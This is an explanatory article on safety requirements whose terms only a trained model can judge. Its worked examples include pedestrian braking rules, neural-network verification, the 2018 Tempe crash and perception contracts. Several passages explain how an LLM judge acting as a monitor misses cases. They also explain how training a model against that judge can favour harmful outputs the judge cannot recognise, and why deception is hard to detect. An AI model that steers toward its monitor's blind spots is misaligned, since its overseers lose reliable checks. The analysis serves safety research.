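# Safety specifications whose terms only a learned model can evaluate

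## What does it mean for a safety requirement to rest on a learned judgment?

A safety specification states what a system must or must not do, precisely enough for a person or a program to check. Engineers routinely write them for machines whose quantities are easy to measure. For example, if a valve must stay shut while the pressure is above 10 bar, a program can compare a sensor reading with that limit, and nobody has to interpret the words. But requirements on AI systems often use words such as "pedestrian", "harm" or "deception", which nobody has managed to define in a form that a computer can check. In practice a trained model decides whether the word applies, so the evidence that one learned system is safe depends on a second learned system. This happens in mathematical proofs about neural networks, in the use of language models to grade other models' outputs, and in monitors that check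 a system while it runs.

A simple example is the requirement "brake whenever a pedestrian is ahead". *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations, contains a version of it. A car must brake automatically when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. The standard defines headway, the onset of braking and the steel plates that road crews lay over trenches, but it doesn't define "pedestrian". It does define "pedestrian test mannequin", and the performance test is whether the car hits the mannequin. The companion regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, describes the adult version as a device with the appearance and radar cross section of an adult pedestrian. Testers run the test on dry pavement, never in rain or fog. These specifications make the test repeatable, but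 a car that stopped for every mannequin and drove into people in wheelchairs would pass it while breaking the requirement.

### The concept, the system and the evaluator

The target concept, C, is what the requirement is about, in this example real pedestrians who are actually ahead. The system whose safety is in question, f, here takes a camera image x and returns a command such as "brake". The learned evaluator, g, is a model trained to classify whether C applies, and here it takes the same image and outputs "yes" or "no". The letters f and g come from *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022), which gives the corresponding rule for stop signs as: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate". The paper calls g a specification network, meaning a neural network used as a term inside an otherwise logical specification.

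C and g are easy to confuse because both are called "pedestrian" in conversation. *The missing link* (2021), which presents a method for arguing that perception components are safe, distinguishes them. It treats the perception task as one function, the "ground truth" of how to do the job, and the component as another function that approximates it. Engineers have the component on disk, but they have only samples of the ground-truth function, in the form of labelled images.

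Formal verification means proving, usually by computer, that a system meets its specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no, typically with a counterexample when the answer is no. The advantage over testing is that a proof holds for every input the property covers, while a test examines only finitely many.

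Some neural networks have safety requirements that can be written as ranges of numbers on their inputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the oldest benchmark in the field, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. It receives five measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft, angles and speeds, and returns one of five advisories. Its designers specified that if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The conditions on the intruder translate into numerical ranges, so "directly ahead" becomes an interval of angles. But a camera image is a long list of pixel values, and no interval of those values corresponds to "pedestrian". Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this distance between meaningful objects and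 the numbers a network receives.

Measuring how often g is right requires a reference standard, which is the procedure whose answers count as correct. Usually this is human labeling, where a person looks at the picture and marks the pedestrians. On the road, nobody is there to label the pictures. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that when engineers monitor ordinary software, the measured state serves as ground truth, but a perception monitor has no ground truth for whether an object exists. Such monitors rely on indirect signs, such as a disagreement between two sensors or an object that disappears from one frame to the next.

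### Why nobody writes the definition down

Xie and colleagues explain why a formal definition of "pedestrian" or "stop sign" cannot replace g. A formal version of the stop-sign rule would have to describe, in terms of pixels, every essential feature of every possible stop sign, including its position, shape and orientation. Anyone who could write that definition could program a detector directly from it, and machine learning would be unnecessary.

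A checkable definition of "pedestrian" would be a procedure that takes an image and returns the right answer, which is what a pedestrian detector does. People train networks to detect pedestrians because they have no such procedure. Cordeiro and colleagues report the usual view that machine learning is for problems where there are examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm. The component is therefore learned for the same reason that it lacks a specification. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry reach a similar conclusion from formal methods. They say that writing a specification for an AI component is hard and "perhaps even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test", that is, if success is measured by agreement with human judgment. *CAMUS* (2019) makes the point with a single image. To state that a car avoided all the pedestrians in an image, one must first know whether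 the image contains any and where they are, and the image alone does not supply that formally.

Safety requirements depend most on learned judgment in classification, where checking an answer is the same problem as producing it. In other tasks, checking can be easier. A program can confirm that a planned route keeps two metres from every obstacle on a map without being able to plan the route itself, so a learned planner can have a specification that can be evaluated without a learned model.

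The argument also rules out only a full definition, and partial ones are easy to write. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives the necessary condition that a pedestrian must be less than 8 feet tall. It proposes using this as a fallback, so that when the trained detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, any object under 8 feet is treated as one. Almost every pedestrian meets this condition, but so do dogs and litter bins, and the report accepts that applying the rule to all objects would be unrealistic. Engineers can also specify how well a car must perceive pedestrians, by detection range, confidence or timing. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) separates this "performance specification" from the "concept specification", which defines what there is to perceive, and reports the view that a complete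 concept specification may be unattainable in an open environment. A requirement to detect pedestrians at 80 metres, for example, specifies the distance precisely but not what counts as a pedestrian.

Another way out is to change the requirement. Seshia and his co-authors propose specifying the behaviour of the whole car, for example that it keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write this as a formula in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what holds over time:

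G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

G stands for "at all times", AV for the autonomous vehicle, and Δ for the required distance. No term in the formula needs a trained model to interpret it, although the car still has to measure the distance somehow. The formula works because the danger to a pedestrian is a collision, and a collision can be described in terms of distance. No similar formula is available for the requirement that a chatbot not deceive.

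### What a proof covers and what it leaves

Suppose, then, that the requirement keeps its word and g interprets it. Call f "unsafe" on a frame if it fails to brake there. The event to avoid is C and unsafe: a pedestrian is ahead and the car does not brake. On any such frame g outputs either "yes" or "no", so the probability splits in two (writing "g" for "g outputs yes"):

P(C and unsafe) = P(C and unsafe and g) + P(C and unsafe and not g)

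Removing a condition from an event can only make the event more probable or leave it as it was. Remove C from the first term on the right and "unsafe" from the second:

**P(C and unsafe) ≤ P(g and unsafe) + P(C and not g)**

P(g and unsafe) involves two networks, f and g, whose weights are all known. A verifier can sometimes prove that f brakes on every image for which g outputs "yes", in which case this term is zero. P(C and not g) is the miss probability, the chance that the target concept C applies but the evaluator g outputs "no". This term does not involve f, so no proof about f can reduce it.

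Suppose pedestrians appear in 1% of frames and g misses them in 2% of those frames. Then P(C and not g) is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so even a flawless proof leaves up to 2 frames in 10,000 uncovered. At ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, that is about seven uncovered frames an hour. Their effect on safety depends on whether they are consecutive. Seven scattered frames, each followed a tenth of a second later by a correct detection, would barely delay braking. Seven in a row last 0.7 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly ten metres. Real misses cluster on particular people. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, involving an Uber test vehicle, several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system never settled on one consistent class for her, according to *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022).

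A proof over all images holds on every road, but the miss probability depends on the mix of scenes the car encounters. If the same car, with the same networks and the same proof, drives through a busy district at night, where pedestrians appear in 5% of frames and g misses 10% of them, the uncovered share rises to 50 frames in 10,000, twenty-five times the earlier figure.

The rule also becomes easier to prove as g misses more pedestrians. If g always outputs "no", then "if g outputs yes, f brakes" is true of any car, so the proof is trivial, but the miss probability is the full 1%. A g that always outputs "yes" misses nobody, but the rule then requires the car never to move. Preventing this requires a limit on the false alarm rate, the share of cases outside the target concept that g flags. The rate has to be very low because such cases are so common. At a rate of 1%, the rule would require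 braking for no one in about 99 of every 10,000 frames, roughly as many as contain pedestrians. The eCFR text addresses this problem by limiting how hard a car may brake in tests for false activation, for which it specifies a steel trench plate.

The inequality gives only an upper bound, so the real figure may be lower. If f brakes for nine in ten of the pedestrians that g misses, the real figure is 0.2 frames in 10,000. But claiming that lower figure requires separate evidence, because networks trained on the same pictures may well miss the same people, and if f fails wherever g does, the bound is exact. For this reason, Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture.

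### Eight levels of specification

A requirement can leave more or less of its interpretation to a trained model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives a useful scale. It proposes combining a safety specification with a mathematical model of the world and a verifier, and ranks ways of obtaining the specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the braking rule.

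| Level | The specification | The braking rule at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody states the rule |
| 1 | A pool of human judges, using high-level intuitions and preferences | People watch recorded drives and rate them |
| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets | A model reads "brake whenever a pedestrian is ahead" and grades each drive |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | "Keep more than Δ from any object while moving" |
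| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural components that tie certain human concepts to physical states | "If g(x) = yes, then f(x) = brake" |
| 5 | Compositional rules that AI writes and humans audit in every part | AI builds up a definition of "pedestrian" from parts, and experts check each one |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties, at great effort | Experts write the definition themselves, along with the rest of safe driving |
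| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | The rule is one small consequence |

At levels 2 and 4, the specification includes a learned evaluator. Level 2 is familiar from chatbots and from AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions with software tools. Developers write a policy in ordinary sentences and give it to an LLM judge, a language model that reads an output and a rule and returns a verdict. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes this as the most common learned safeguard for agents, with a separate judge checking the agent's inputs and outputs, or its actions. The drawback, according to the paper, is that nobody can reason formally about the judge's behaviour.

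The inequality applies to such a judge almost unchanged. Let C be "this action breaks the policy" and let "unsafe" mean that the action goes ahead. If a few lines of ordinary code block every action the judge flags, P(g and unsafe) is zero, and showing this requires no theorem about neural networks. Only the miss probability remains, and it depends on how well the judge decides what each word means, which exceptions apply, and how clauses combine when they conflict.

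At level 4 the logic is explicit, and a network decides only whether a single concept applies. A reader can see what the formula requires, a verifier can process it, and testers can examine g on one narrow question instead of a whole policy. But the neural components remain what Dalrymple and colleagues call "uninterpreted", meaning that nobody can explain how they connect the concept to the physical state. A higher level on the scale also does not make g more accurate. A big general-purpose model at level 2 might recognise a person in a carnival costume whom a small network, chosen because a verifier could handle it, would miss. The scale ranks levels by what each would deliver if it worked, and does not measure how often a learned evaluator works.

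### Error, pressure and the reference standard

Three separate difficulties stand in the way of answering that question, and people who argue about learned judges often have different ones in mind.

The most familiar kind of failure is ordinary error, where the evaluator gets some cases wrong. If labelled examples resemble the cases the evaluator will meet, testers can use them to estimate the miss probability, with a margin of error.

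Optimisation pressure is training or selection that favours whatever g scores well, including what g scores well by mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues connect it with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy for harm may closely match people's judgments of harm in normal conditions but diverge from them when a system optimises for it. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable, especially for systems that are good at planning. Under this pressure, the term P(C and not g) in the inequality is no longer constant.

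The last difficulty is the lack of an independent reference standard. To estimate P(C and not g), someone must determine, without using g, when C holds. Otherwise, the records would look much the same whether the evaluator was excellent or useless.

The main problem with "pedestrian" is that models often make ordinary mistakes in applying the term. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reports earlier research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that automatic braking for pedestrians cut the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% but had a negligible effect on dark roads. In night tests by the motoring association AAA, cars avoided the pedestrian in none of the trials in 2019 and in 60% of them in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. High-visibility clothing like that worn by roadside crews sometimes helped and sometimes prevented detection completely. On 24 November 2026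 the US road-safety regulator proposed moving the deadline for the federal standard from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown trouble at high speed and in low light. These figures describe whole braking systems rather than g alone, but testers can measure such errors because a person can check what was in the road. Few cases are borderline, such as someone climbing off a scooter.

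Optimisation pressure does limited harm here because pedestrians do not change their behaviour to exploit a network's errors, so training f against g leaves the miss probability roughly unchanged. However, training can bring the actual failure rate closer to the bound, since an f trained on g's outputs may learn not to brake for people g fails to detect.

The reference standard becomes less definite when the term is "harm". Whether a piece of advice is harmful can depend on diverse facts about the world, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, and "harm" is also vague, with edge cases where people disagree about whether anyone was harmed. More facts would settle only some of these cases. Suppose one careful annotator marks 100 of 10,000 chatbot answers as harmful, and another marks the same 100 and 50 more. If g flags 95 of the shared 100 and none of the other 50, the miss probability is 5 in 10,000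 by the first annotator's labels and 55 in 10,000 by the second's. The evaluator is the same in both calculations, and testing it further can't determine which figure is right.

Optimisation pressure is a much bigger worry for "harm" than for "pedestrian", because g is judging f's own output. If 1% of answers are harmful at first and g misses 2% of those, then 2 in 10,000 answers are harmful and undetected. Training f to produce answers that g approves may favour the kinds of harmful answer that g cannot recognise. If these come to make up 1% of the output, the share of answers that are harmful and undetected is fifty times higher, yet g would still miss only 2% of the harmful answers in the old test set. The numbers are invented, but this can occur whenever g fails to recognise some harmful answers and training rewards f for producing them.

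"Deception" has both of these problems, and its reference standard is even weaker. Suppose a model tells a user that an unsafe medicine is safe. The same answer could be a mistake or a deception, depending on what the model had represented internally about the medicine. An annotator with the transcript and a pharmacology textbook can label the answer false. To label it deceptive, they would have to find out what the model "believed", which Dalrymple and colleagues warn is hard to determine with confidence for a black-box model. Training makes the problem worse, because a process that penalises only the deception g flags treats an undetected lie like an honest answer. Researchers can get firm labels by instructing a model to lie and running a detector on the result, but lies told on instruction may not resemble the ones the detector is meant to catch.

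## What can be proved about a car that must recognise stop signs and pedestrians?

Stop signs and pedestrians are favourable cases for proof, because a person can check whether one was present and neither adapts to a network's mistakes. Some researchers keep words like "pedestrian" in the specification and include a trained network to interpret them. Others rewrite the requirement so that it no longer depends on recognising anything.

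### How a solver checks the stop-sign rule

Xie and colleagues call their method neuro-symbolic verification because it combines neural networks with symbolic logic. An engineer first trains a network g to detect stop signs, then states the rule that the car's controller f must slow the car on every image for which g outputs "yes".

The next step turns the networks into arithmetic. A common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If Y is the total and X is the output, two constraints describe the neuron completely:

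- if Y ≤ 0, then X = 0
- if Y > 0, then X = Y

Writing such constraints for every neuron in f and g gives one long formula, which is true of exactly the numbers that the two networks would compute. The engineer then adds the opposite of the requirement, that g outputs "yes" and f does not output "decelerate". A solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a set of constraints, then looks for an image that satisfies all of these constraints. Any image it finds is a counterexample that the engineer can look at. If the solver proves that no such image exists, the requirement holds for all images.

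Suppose an image is a single number x between 0 and 1, the share of it that is red. Let g output "yes" when x is above 0.6, and let f decelerate when x is above 0.5. A counterexample would need an x above 0.6 but not above 0.5, which is impossible, so the rule is proved. If f decelerated only above 0.7, the solver could return x = 0.65 as a counterexample.

In general, f satisfies the rule exactly when the negated formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of numbers makes it true. The word "satisfiable" in the paper's theorem is a slip, since the background section states the condition correctly.

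### Fifty proofs in 2,200 attempts

Xie and colleagues tried the method on two public image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of German traffic signs. None of the networks drove a car. In these tests f named the digit or sign in an image, and g recognised a single class, so the stop-sign rule became "if g detects class c, f outputs c". They also tested two other properties, with these results:

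| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If g detects class c, f outputs c | Counterexamples, apart from one timeout | Proved every time |
| If the image resembles the training data, f is confident in its answer | Counterexamples every time | Counterexamples every time |
| f and g compute nearly the same function | Counterexamples every time | Counterexamples every time |

The networks were tiny, and the researchers shrank the sign images to 16 by 16 pixels to keep the problem manageable. For the rule in the top row, the sign classifier f had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, and g had three hidden layers of 5. Only 50 of the 2,200 tasks ended in a proof, covering ten signs with five pairs of networks for each. A verifier is meant to find violations, and nobody had trained these networks to satisfy the properties, so the many counterexamples don't count against the method.

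The 50 proofs are harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues think that f satisfied the rule because the sign images had such low resolution. But the proofs would also succeed if g never output "yes", because the rule would then be vacuously true. This is a real possibility because most training images do not show the one sign that g is meant to detect, so a very small network can get most of them right by always answering "no". The paper reports no check that g ever outputs "yes". Asking the solver for any image on which it does would test this, but the solver might return an image of pure noise, so running g on labelled photographs of the sign would be a better test.

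A g that works well can still fail on the same inputs as f. In the one-number example, suppose a faded stop sign has x = 0.4. Then g outputs "no" and f doesn't decelerate, so the car drives past the sign without breaking the rule as written. Such cases count toward the miss probability. To guard against them, Xie and colleagues recommend using different data, architectures and training settings for f and g. Separate data helps if only one collection contains faded signs, but it helps much less if both consist of clean signs photographed in good weather. The paper doesn't measure how much protection the separation gives.

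Xie and colleagues also suggest that regulators, or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could supply g as a reference network. Testers could then examine one network very thoroughly for every manufacturer. But if that network failed to recognise a sign, no manufacturer's proof would cover it.

Another difficulty is that most 16-by-16 grids of numbers look like nothing a camera would produce. When the researchers verified the confidence property for digits over all possible images, the counterexamples were often random noise. They then added an autoencoder, a network that is trained to reproduce its input and does so badly when the input is unlike its training data. When they restricted the property to images that the autoencoder reproduced well, the counterexamples looked like digits. These are more useful for debugging, but the specification now depends on a trained model to define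 "realistic image" as well. If the autoencoder reproduces an unusual but real scene badly, the proof does not cover that scene.

Solvers have improved since 2022. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialised solvers can now verify properties of networks with up to millions of neurons. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) still considers most realistic, state-of-the-art vision networks out of reach because they can have billions of parameters. A faster solver would help with the proof about f and g, but it would not correct g's misses.

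### Would a rule without classes have prevented the Tempe crash?

A system-level specification, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object, does not use g. The 2018 crash in Tempe is a useful test of this idea because the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian, and the problems began when the system tried to classify her.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at 45 mph when Elaine Herzberg pushed a bicycle across the road ahead of it, where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but did not predict her path correctly, and it did not slow down.

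The system used the classification to predict where she would go next. A vehicle will probably continue along its lane, while someone on foot may well be crossing. Streetsblog's *Report Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that, as the classification kept changing, the system was "unable to correctly predict the path of the detected object". The software could not label her a pedestrian because it could give an object that label only near a crosswalk, according to an investigators' document that NBC Boston quotes.

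WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that, with 1.2 seconds left, the system recognised that Herzberg was moving into the SUV's path, although it still classified her as a bicycle. By then it could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking just to make a collision less severe. It relied on the operator to take over, but the operator was looking down at her phone. The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

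A rough calculation suggests that a rule that did not classify objects would have left enough room to stop. Such a rule might require the car to brake hard for anything within 2 metres of the strip of road it was about to drive over. If Herzberg walked at 1.4 metres a second and the SUV hit her one metre inside that strip, she would have triggered the rule 3 metres before the point of impact, about 2.1 seconds before the crash. At 40 mph, the SUV was then about 38 metres away. Braking at 7 metres per second squared stops a car from that speed in about 23 metres, or 32 metres if the brakes take half a second to respond. A rule that also projected each object's current motion forward in a straight line could have triggered earlier, still without classifying the object.

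Uber told investigators that its later software would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). But that version would also have identified Herzberg correctly, so the figure doesn't show what ignoring classes would have achieved alone. The crash also had causes other than classification, and the NTSB lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

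A class-free rule causes needless braking, because the car must respond to a drifting plastic bag, or to an object that isn't there, as it would to a child. Researchers at the University of Southern California and Arizona State University found that such phantom objects were common when they tested two popular detectors on driving videos, according to USC Viterbi. A car that brakes hard for them risks being hit from behind. A car that must stay 2 metres from everything also cannot use a narrow street with vehicles parked on both sides.

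The same researchers wrote "sanity conditions", which need neither a definition of "pedestrian" nor labelled images, and checked the detectors' output against them. One condition was that an object cannot appear in one video frame and vanish in the next. In the Tempe crash, a condition that an object must not change from a vehicle into a bicyclist would have exposed the fault without anyone establishing what the object was. However, a detector that classified the pedestrian as a vehicle throughout would have passed.

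### From a detector's mistakes to a probability of stopping

How much a class-free rule would help in general depends on whether detectors more often misname pedestrians or miss them completely. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a Caltech thesis chapter adapted from papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn, Murray and others, gives relevant figures for PointPillars, a detector that uses only lidar (distance measurements by laser). The researchers ran it on 6,019 scans from nuScenes, a public collection of annotated driving scenes. The confusion matrix below counts how often each true class received each output.

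| Detector's output | Pedestrian present | Other object present | Nothing annotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 14,884 | 751 | 2,488 |
| Other object | 650 | 48,693 | 1,760 |
| Nothing | 7,966 | 14,921 | 29,748 |

Of the 23,500 pedestrians in the left-hand column, the detector correctly identified 63.3%, misclassified 2.8% and missed 33.9%. A car that reacted to every detected object, whatever its class, would respond to 66.1% of pedestrians instead of 63.3%. Misclassification, the kind of error made in Tempe, accounts for a small share of this detector's failures on pedestrians.

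The table also shows that if the car reacted only to detections labelled "pedestrian", 3,239 of its reactions would be to something else or to nothing. If it reacted to every detection, that number would rise to 53,692, or about 78 more such reactions for each additional pedestrian it reacted to. Most of these objects were nowhere near the car's path, and braking for a real vehicle in the path is correct, so a usable rule must depend heavily on where an object is. For 4,248 detections, 6% of the total, the annotators had marked nothing, although some of these may be real things that they skipped.

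Badithela and colleagues use such a table to calculate how likely a car is to obey a requirement written in temporal logic. In their example, a car approaches a crosswalk along a road divided into one-metre cells. If a pedestrian is waiting, it must stop in the last cell before the crosswalk. If not, it must not stop there, and in neither case may it stop earlier. The calculation has four steps:

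1. Divide each column of the table by its total, to get the probability of each output given what is really there.
2. At each moment, let the detector produce an output with those probabilities, and let the car's controller choose a speed accordingly.
3. Combine the results into a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A state here is the car's position and speed, together with what is at the crosswalk.
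4. Use a program called a probabilistic model checker to add up the probabilities of all the sequences that satisfy the requirement.

To see how errors accumulate, imagine a controller that needs two correct detections in a row. With a detection rate of 0.633, and if the two are independent, it succeeds with probability 0.633 × 0.633 = 0.40. The real controller is more complicated, so the researchers computed the probability for many different error rates and fitted a straight line underneath the results. Writing TP for the share of pedestrians that the detector finds and names correctly, and P for the probability that the car behaves as required when a pedestrian is present, they obtained:

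**P ≥ 1.58 × TP − 0.622, for TP of at least 0.6**

With TP = 0.633, the bound is 0.38. PointPillars did hardly better at close range, correctly identifying 1,849 of the 2,907 pedestrians within 10 metres, which again gives a bound of 0.38. The bound would be 0.80 with a TP of 0.9 and 0.94 with a TP of 0.99.

The calculation also works in reverse, which may be more useful to engineers. The thesis sets a target of P ≥ 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk, and derives that TP must be at least 1.02 − 0.063d. The detector therefore has to find about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and about 70% at a distance of 5. PointPillars falls short of both. The team building the detector can use human labels to test whether it meets this requirement, without knowing anything about the controller.

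The result also depends on what counts as an error. A car that should stop for a group of three people doesn't need to detect all three. Another table therefore records only whether the detector was right that there was a pedestrian at all. In scans where the only annotated objects within 10 metres were pedestrians, it was right 72% of the time. But this measure is too generous, because detecting a person behind the car can make up for missing one in front. Dividing the surroundings into patches about as wide as a car lowered the figure to 65%.

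Detecting more pedestrians does not always make this car more likely to meet its full specification. A detector can find more pedestrians by labelling more things as pedestrians, but the car will then sometimes stop when nobody is there, which the specification also forbids.

The method's greatest weakness is its assumption that each look at an object is independent of the others. Suppose a car stops if it detects a pedestrian in at least one of five looks, and each look has a 0.367 probability of a miss. If misses are independent, the car fails to stop about 0.7% of the time (0.367 to the fifth power). If the detector keeps missing any pedestrian it misses once, perhaps because of dark clothing, the car fails 37% of the time. The model also omits tracking and assumes that the scene is static and each object's location is known exactly. The thesis acknowledges that its probabilities of meeting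 the specification are far below the level often expected of safety-critical systems, which is between one failure in a million and one in a billion. According to the thesis, better detectors, several types of sensor and tracking should narrow the gap.

Human annotators decided what was a pedestrian once, before the car drove anywhere, so this specification contains no learned evaluator. The probability is therefore valid only for roads that resemble the annotated ones, and it needs a margin of error because it comes from a limited sample. Mitra and colleagues describe a similar analysis, which included confidence intervals, of an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera.

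### Proving safety for a limited perception error

A different approach is to assume a limit on perception errors, prove that the vehicle is safe if errors stay within that limit, and then test whether they do. The limit is called a perception contract. Daggitt and colleagues verify a simple numerical example of this approach, although they do not use the term.

A car drives along a straight road 6 units wide while a varying wind pushes it sideways. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line, and a small neural network uses the last two readings to adjust the car's sideways velocity. The aim is to prove that the car never leaves the road if the sensor's error never exceeds 0.25 and the wind never changes by more than 1 between steps.

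Let p be the car's true position now, p₀ its position one step earlier, and c the network's adjustment to the velocity. Without any adjustment or change in the wind, the car would move as far in the next step as it did in the last one, which was p − p₀. So its next position is:

next position = 2p − p₀ + c + change in wind

The network doesn't have p and p₀, only the readings r and r₀. Each reading is the true position plus an error, e or e₀. Substituting these gives:

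next position = (c + 2r − r₀) − 2e + e₀ + change in wind

Only the part in brackets depends on the network, and it consists entirely of numbers that a verifier can work with. Daggitt and colleagues use a solver to prove that its absolute value stays below 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre. The errors add at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the wind adds at most 1, so the total is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3, the distance from the centre to the edge of the road. The car is therefore still on the road, so its next reading is within 3.25 of the centre and the same argument applies again. They use a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, to confirm that this continues for ever.

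If the sensor could be wrong by 0.35, the total would be 3.3 and the proof would fail. The proof therefore relies on a contract that the sensor's error is at most 0.25, which Daggitt and colleagues assume. If a camera and a vision network replaced the sensor, someone would have to find out whether their error stayed within that limit.

A single limit on the error is often stricter than necessary, because a car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error than one near the edge. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that learns more flexible contracts from images with known true positions. The program proposes a set of rules relating the true position to the estimate, and a logic engine checks whether the vehicle remains safe when it acts on any estimate the rules allow. If not, the engine returns a counterexample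 and the program tries again. The paper applies this method to an electric vehicle that keeps to its lane and a farm robot that follows rows of crops.

The theorem from Mitra and colleagues has two main conditions. The mathematical model of the surroundings must cover everything the real surroundings can do, and the vision system must satisfy the contract in every situation the vehicle can reach. Nobody can prove the second condition, because nobody has a formal account of which images go with which positions. Mitra and colleagues add that tools for verifying neural networks can't help, because they relate a network's output to its input, whereas a contract relates the output to the true state in which the image was taken.

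The remaining option is testing. If 3,000 representative and independent frames contain no violation, a tester can be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than 1 frame in 1,000. At ten frames a second, that still allows up to 36 violations an hour. Testers can at least measure a vehicle's position with instruments, so the reference standard doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Mitra and colleagues also describe using contracts to find the conditions in which a system is safe, such as the sun angles at which an aircraft can land by camera.

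Contracts suit lane keeping better than pedestrian detection. A lane-keeping system always produces an estimate that testers can compare with the truth, but a detector that overlooks a pedestrian produces no estimate to compare. The contract would have to say that every object within a certain range appears in the output, so it would still depend on the probability of a miss, now for objects instead of pedestrians.

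A contract can't trigger a warning while the car is driving either, because checking it requires the true position. Mitra and colleagues survey work that avoids this problem for the taxiing aircraft. The researchers leave out the camera and the network, assume that perception might report anything, and calculate which sequences of reports would keep the aircraft on the taxiway. A monitor can then compare the actual reports with these sequences without knowing the true position.

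### Simulators, human eyesight and mannequins

Three other proposals keep the word "pedestrian" but replace its definition with something easier to check.

*CAMUS* proposes using a simulator, which draws a street from settings such as the number of pedestrians and their positions, so the correct answer for any simulated image is already known. Engineers could translate both the simulator and the network into logic and prove that, for every possible setting, the network recovers the pedestrians' positions to within a small error. This would be a perception contract that can be proved to hold, because the true state is part of the formula. But "pedestrian" then means whatever the simulator draws as one. The example in *CAMUS* is very simple, with obstacles one pixel wide on a black-and-white grid and a network that must give a warning when an obstacle is in the bottom half. The paper gives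 no results for it.

A realistic simulator is much harder to translate into logic. Mitra and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to train a neural network to generate the camera images, so that a solver can analyse both this network and the vision network together. This makes the proof possible for a taxiing aircraft, but the specification again includes a learned model, and the proof covers only the images that this model can generate.

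*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, by Hu, Salay and colleagues, proposes human eyesight as the standard. If a change to an image makes no difference to a person, it should make no difference to the detector. This requirement doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian, only a way to determine which changes people would not notice. The paper demonstrates this by adding random noise to one street photograph. According to the paper's measure of visibility, people can't see noise with a variance of up to 0.067. At a variance of only 0.001, the detector YOLO v4 already mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car it had previously missed.

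No person judged the noisy pictures, however. The measure was a formula based on research into human vision, and its limit looks doubtful. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 means a typical pixel changes by about a quarter of the full range, which most people would notice immediately. The much weaker noise that confused YOLO may still count as a fair test. The requirement also covers only consistency, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in both the original and the noisy picture satisfies it. It applies only to changes that can be written as a formula, and Hu and colleagues leave others, such as a change of clothes, to future work.

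The mannequins in the US braking standard are the most practical substitute. The test needs no learned evaluator and no judgment about what the object is. People can find and correct mistakes in such a specification. An amendment in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected one in the test where a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. But manufacturers know the mannequins and scenes in advance and can tune their systems to them.

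Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply with the rule, and a proposed extension would give them two more years. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how the industry asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, obtained only small changes, and sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month at the government's request. In March 2026 the government told the court that it was preparing to propose the extension, and NHTSA announced the proposal in November.

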